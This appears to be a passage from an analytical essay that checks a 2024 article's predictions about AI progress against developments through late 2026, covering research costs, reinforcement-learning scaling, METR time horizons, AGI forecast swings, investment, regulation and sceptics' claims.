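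Some of that improvement may come from familiarity with the benchmark, which has been public since 2019, and the same models do worse on the newer versions. The o3 prices are also rough, because OpenAI never sold the preview model and ARC Prize used the prices of other products instead. ARC Prize first estimated about $3,000 a puzzle for the expensive run. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* reported a revision to perhaps $30,000, and ARC Prize later settled on $4,560.

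### Whether an AI researcher costs more than a human one

Lovely's most specific prediction about cost was that the first AI systems able to do advanced research would cost more than the people they replaced. He thought o3 fitted this. It cost between $17 and thousands of dollars per ARC-AGI puzzle, by the estimates of the time, while a person would do one for $5 to $10. He expected the difference to disappear quickly if prices kept falling, and it did: Opus 4.6 was cheaper than the $5 or so that ARC Prize had paid people. (Vahdati and colleagues still rate the most efficient models as 20 to 40 times more expensive than human effort, but they must have in mind a much cheaper human than the ones ARC Prize hired.)

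In the same month as Lovely's article, METR published a comparison more relevant to research than grid puzzles are. It gave AI agents and human experts the same machine-learning research tasks. As Lovely describes it in TIME, the agents did better when both sides had two hours. With eight hours, the median expert did better, though the best agents still beat more than a third of the experts. METR also stressed that the agents were much cheaper.

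This doesn't refute the prediction, because agents that do worse than the median engineer over a working day can't yet do the engineer's job. But it did affect Lovely's expectations. In his post about o3, he guessed that the model would be more expensive than earlier agents on METR's tasks but "still cheaper than the human experts".

By 2026 there were cost figures for actual research. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, Anthropic (2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a candidate American standard for digital signatures meant to withstand quantum computers. The model worked for 60 hours, and its usage cost about $100,000, or nearly $1,700 an hour.

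No cryptographer earns anything like that, so Lovely was right about the cost per hour. But he may well have been wrong about the cost of getting the result, since experts had examined HAWK for two years without finding the attack, and nobody knows how much it would have cost to pay them until they found it. The $100,000 also excludes the researcher's salary, the cost of training the model and any failed attempts on other schemes.

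*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in ordinary work at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days, which is as much as a well-paid researcher earns. But OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models, and the researchers were using the AI alongside their own work. OpenAI's agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The spending figure shows what OpenAI thinks the help is worth, but it is weak evidence of what a full replacement would cost.

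Neither number shows which is cheaper for the same work. But they count against Lovely's comparison with cultured meat, because labs were buying a great deal of AI research in 2026 even though it was expensive.

### Whether reinforcement learning ran out

Lovely's other caveat was that reasoning models might also plateau. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, published in May 2025, explained why the models' rapid early progress might not last. OpenAI had used ten times as much compute for o3's reasoning training as for o1's four months earlier. It could scale up this quickly because it had started with so little compute. Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek had spent about $1 million on R1's reasoning training, roughly a fifth of what it spent on pretraining.

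Epoch AI thought the compute used for reasoning training might catch up with that of the largest training runs within a year. After that, it could grow only as fast as training compute in general, about fourfold a year, and progress might slow. Labs might also run out of suitable problems, or find that skill at mathematics and code didn't carry over to less tidy work. But Epoch AI noted that better data and algorithms could keep the models improving after compute growth slowed.

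Ord made a more pessimistic case in November 2025. On OpenAI's chart for o1, 100 times more reinforcement learning raised the AIME score from about 33% to 66%, a slope roughly half as steep as the one for test-time compute. Going from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning, compared with 100 times more thinking per answer. The training curve for o3 fits this, rising from 26% to 88% with 10,000 times more training compute.

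Like Epoch AI, Ord thought that scaling up reinforcement learning was good value only while it made up a small share of the total training cost. Once it costs as much as pretraining, increasing it tenfold multiplies the total by 5.5, from 2 units to 11. A chart from Elon Musk's xAI suggested that Grok 4 had already reached that point in July 2025. Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability beyond GPT-5, and then "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". After that, most gains would have to come from longer and more expensive answers.

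Ord's arithmetic is sound, but the slopes come mainly from one company's models on one mathematics exam. His estimate that reinforcement learning would need a millionfold increase to match one GPT generation combines those slopes with other rough estimates, including one from board games. The calculation also assumes the method stays the same, so it can't show what better training problems or a better base model would add.

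The slowdown hadn't shown up by late 2026. The best FrontierMath score more than doubled between the end of 2025 and September 2026, although some of that gain came from the corrected problems. Todd writes that pretraining, reinforcement learning, test-time compute and the software around agents have all continued to produce progress. Ivanov also found that the scores of open-weight models kept rising even with the quality of the base model held constant.

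Ord could still be right that extra reinforcement learning compute has become poor value for money, because the leading labs don't publish how much they use. But Anthropic said in December 2026 that most of its models from that year took less than 10^26 operations to train. Epoch AI had already estimated in May 2025 that the largest training runs exceeded that level. If Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning, its models improved without the enormous increases in training compute that Ord considered unaffordable.

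## The pace of progress, AGI forecasts, investment and regulation after 2024

Lovely ended by forecasting that AI would keep improving, "albeit at a slower pace" than in the dozen years since AlexNet. Nobody can test this properly, because no measure of ability covers the whole period. AlexNet sorted photographs into categories and would score zero on the tests people now use to compare language models. Figures for training compute go back to 2012, but compute is an input and has become a poor guide to results. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than five times the training compute that outsiders estimate for GPT-4, a far weaker model from three years earlier.

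It is possible to ask something narrower, which is whether progress after November 2024 was slower than in the few years before.

### Time horizons and capability scores

The most useful measure for this is METR's "time horizon", introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and has an AI agent attempt the same tasks. The agent's time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which a curve fitted to its success rate crosses 50%. A model with a two-hour time horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, however long the model takes.

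According to METR (2026), the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at 185 days in 2024 and about 135 days in 2025. Doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by about 3.3 a year, and doubling every 135 days multiplies it by 6.5.

The first two figures below come from METR, and the other two from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a 2026 post by Ajeya Cotra, the METR researcher who studied OpenAI's loss figures.

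| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | about 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |

That is nearly four doublings in a year. I wouldn't rely on the exact rate, because it depends on the choice of models and METR changed its set of tasks partway through. METR had also timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

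Treating every doubling as equal is also a statistical problem. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are about as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes some earlier progress look less impressive, but it doesn't explain away the gains in the table, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past the easier range.

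METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review article, puts the doubling time on METR's earlier chart at four months and reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially. The update added longer and more open-ended tasks, and models did worse where the work required judgement. One task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the results useful.

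Epoch AI's capabilities index has no natural zero, so progress on it is better expressed in points per year than as a doubling time. OpenAI's models gained about 49 points between GPT-4o in May 2024 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, or about 20 points a year. METR used Anthropic's internal version of the index to study progress at that company, and found that capabilities had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone could also be explained by a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged pace. The case for a general acceleration depends on models that Anthropic had not released.

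Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks like these badly overstate what AI can do in real work. Extrapolating from the capabilities index, Naam estimates that the best model in September 2026 had a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate from its own staff's work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). When Naam uses the same models on both sides of the comparison, the ratios fall to 33 and 41.

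Those gaps are still enormous, but an 80% threshold is very sensitive to tasks nobody could complete. If more than a fifth of the requests are impossible as written, no model can reach 80%. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections to the argument, along with the possibility that Anthropic is far ahead of the other two companies.

Naam has a good case about the level of ability, and Hong (2026) supports it in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of six models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees. Lovely's worry in June 2024 that benchmark scores would rise faster than usefulness has held up well. But none of this shows a slowdown. On speed, Naam objects that OpenAI's internal horizon grew more slowly than the steepest forecasts implied. By OpenAI's own figures, its agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour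 research tasks doubled between March and October 2026.

The claim of "a slower pace" was probably wrong about the two years that followed, at least for work that a computer can check. It can't be judged right or wrong as a comparison with everything since 2012.

### What a wall would have caused

In June 2024, Lovely wrote that if deep learning hit a real wall, the results would be a collapse in AI investment, triumphant sceptics, less appetite for regulation and longer AI timelines. Investment didn't collapse, but that doesn't show Lovely was wrong about the effects of a wall, because "Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?" claimed only a plateau in pretraining.

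The investment boom is weaker evidence that deep learning had not hit a wall than it may seem, because investors act on what they believe about AI and can be wrong for years. The same is true of forecasters, whose views changed direction twice.

### Forecasts of AGI from 2024 to 2026

Wiblin (2026), who hosts the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes the first two swings in opinion. After OpenAI released its reasoning models, expectations that transformative AGI would come soon "swept the AI world" in early 2025. In the second half of the year, people pushed their forecasts back until they were even later than before reasoning models existed.

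Greenblatt's reaction to GPT-5 helps explain why. He had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour time horizon by August. GPT-5's was a little over two hours. By this measure, progress was still about 50% faster than the historical rate, but without any very large jumps. People who had expected explosive progress could be disappointed by this even if progress had not slowed.

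The forecasts then moved earlier again. The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. One of its milestones is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their timelines had shortened only slightly. They had also grown unhappy with basing forecasts on time horizons, because nobody knew what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

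Less than three months later, the group changed its forecasts drastically. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, dated 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. With such an AI, a company would do better using only AI researchers than using the best human researchers without AI. Even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

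Their biggest reason was METR's study of Anthropic. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the twofold acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which is about 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). In Kokotajlo's earlier model, a speed-up that large by November 2026 had less than a 4% chance.

They then projected the trend forward in several ways. Extrapolating the models' "research taste", roughly their skill at choosing what to try, gave July or September 2027. Extrapolating what staff said about their own productivity gave mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to histories that matched METR's estimate, gave February 2027. Most of these dates fall in 2027, but the methods rely on much the same information about one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

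That information is hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure which was right. I think the update was reasonable for people who trust METR, but a forecast that moves by more than a year because of one document can move back after the next.

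### Lovely's error among other people's

Lovely was one of many who expected too little progress. In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and found that the general public and superforecasters, people with the best record of predicting geopolitical events, had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and allowing 6 to 18 months for whatever they promised in six months would have worked well.

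Forecasts about mathematics were the furthest off. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would solve something like a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked AI solution to one of those problems, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

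Todd's explanation of his own mistakes also fits Lovely's mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, but in early 2025 it was unclear whether this would last, so Todd often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. Lovely wrote several months earlier, with even less evidence of the new trend. Todd also hadn't appreciated that early benchmark gains can be more significant than they look, since a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

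Epoch AI found that median forecasts of 2025 benchmark scores were mostly close. The one big miss was on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, where forecasters expected 62% and models reached 82%. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March thought this was clearly too conservative. Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra's mid-year review, also revisits a prediction that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal, though it was ambiguous whether that prediction had failed.

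AI progress was slower than in *AI 2027*, the most famous fast forecast, but faster than in nearly all the other forecasts. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to 75%.

### Investment and regulation

Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. According to Todd's figures, they had already reached $100 billion in July. Anthropic alone was at around $65 billion in September, while *AI 2027* had projected $38 billion for the largest AI company that month. Anthropic also went public in what Newsroom America calls a blockbuster share offering.

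Spending on hardware kept growing too, though more slowly than before. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. This is one of the few measures for which "a slower pace" is clearly accurate.

Lovely had remarked that if AGI required compute to become several orders of magnitude cheaper, OpenAI, with operating costs of nearly $10 billion in 2024, "may not stick around long enough" to see it. Two years later, OpenAI was still in business and releasing leading models. The remark implied that the company wouldn't have much to sell until compute prices fell, but customers were willing to pay a great deal for models well short of AGI. Whether OpenAI will last until AGI remains unsettled, because AGI hasn't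 arrived and the company's revenue doesn't guarantee a profit.

Governments didn't obviously lose interest in regulation either. California and New York both enacted laws on frontier AI in late 2025, while forecasts of AGI were moving later. California's SB 53 makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. Illinois followed in July 2026 with the first state law to require annual independent audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. In August the European Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary scheme for the American government to examine models before release. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence, which has not become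 law. Belief in a slowdown may have weakened support for regulation, but not enough to stop the state laws. The effect of expecting rapid progress is easier to see. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause because they expect so much to happen in 2027.

### Whether the sceptics were right

Sceptics claiming victory is the only item on Lovely's list that happened on time, whether or not deep learning had hit a wall. Marcus had published *CONFIRMED* a few days before the article, and in its subtitle he predicted "the likely financial collapse of the Generative AI bubble", which hasn't happened.

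The argument in the 2022 essay was better than the prediction. In Fortune (2025), Marcus recalled writing that there were "serious holes in the scaling argument", the first being that the measures that had scaled didn't capture what mattered. He also said that scale alone would not stop models from making things up or teach them abstraction. GPT-4.5 gives some support to the claim about making things up, since the extra scale greatly improved its factual accuracy but it still failed to answer more than a third of SimpleQA's questions correctly.

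In early 2025 Marcus claimed that reasoning models also vindicated his essay, which had said that the field would need new techniques besides pure language models. He acknowledged that test-time compute was working to some degree "for a while, anyway", and complained that people such as Sutskever and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, were now repeating the essay's conclusions without giving credit.

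This is partly right. Anyone who believed in 2022 that bigger pretraining runs alone would be enough was wrong, and Marcus said so when it was unpopular. But the claim in the title was that deep learning was hitting a wall, and reasoning models are still deep learning, trained with large amounts of compute. CFG had already made a version of this argument in November 2024, when it warned against inferring a general slowdown from trouble in pretraining.

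Marcus favored a specific alternative, neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and symbols. Reasoning training arguably includes a little of this, because it uses ordinary software to check answers and run tests. But the network still does the reasoning, and the software is mostly used to determine whether it succeeded, so calling this neurosymbolic would stretch the term.

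The sceptics' specific forecasts have held up less well than their general points. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted the kind of progress in mathematics that followed in 2026. Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy", as Todd records.

### Infrastructure as a brake

Lovely's most hopeful suggestion was that shortages of chips and power might slow runaway AI self-improvement and give people more time to react.

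Altman used to make a related argument that it was better to build AGI early, while there was little spare computing capacity (a "compute overhang") for it to expand into. As Obsolete points out, he began pushing for gigantic data centres in February 2024, which would create the surplus he had warned about.

METR's study is the first direct evidence on this, and it isn't encouraging. Mowshowitz reports that METR observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration at Anthropic. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of the individual bottlenecks, so outsiders can't see what METR concluded about chips or power.

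The small training runs behind most of Anthropic's 2026 models also suggest that a company can make a lot of progress through better algorithms without a bigger cluster. But finding better algorithms takes experiments, which use a great deal of compute. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in training compute to slow AI progress, before counting any help from automation. A twofold speed-up, with people still doing part of the research, is too early a stage to show whether limited compute will hold back progress. That limit would matter most once AI could do nearly all of the research and the supply of compute for experiments became the main constraint.
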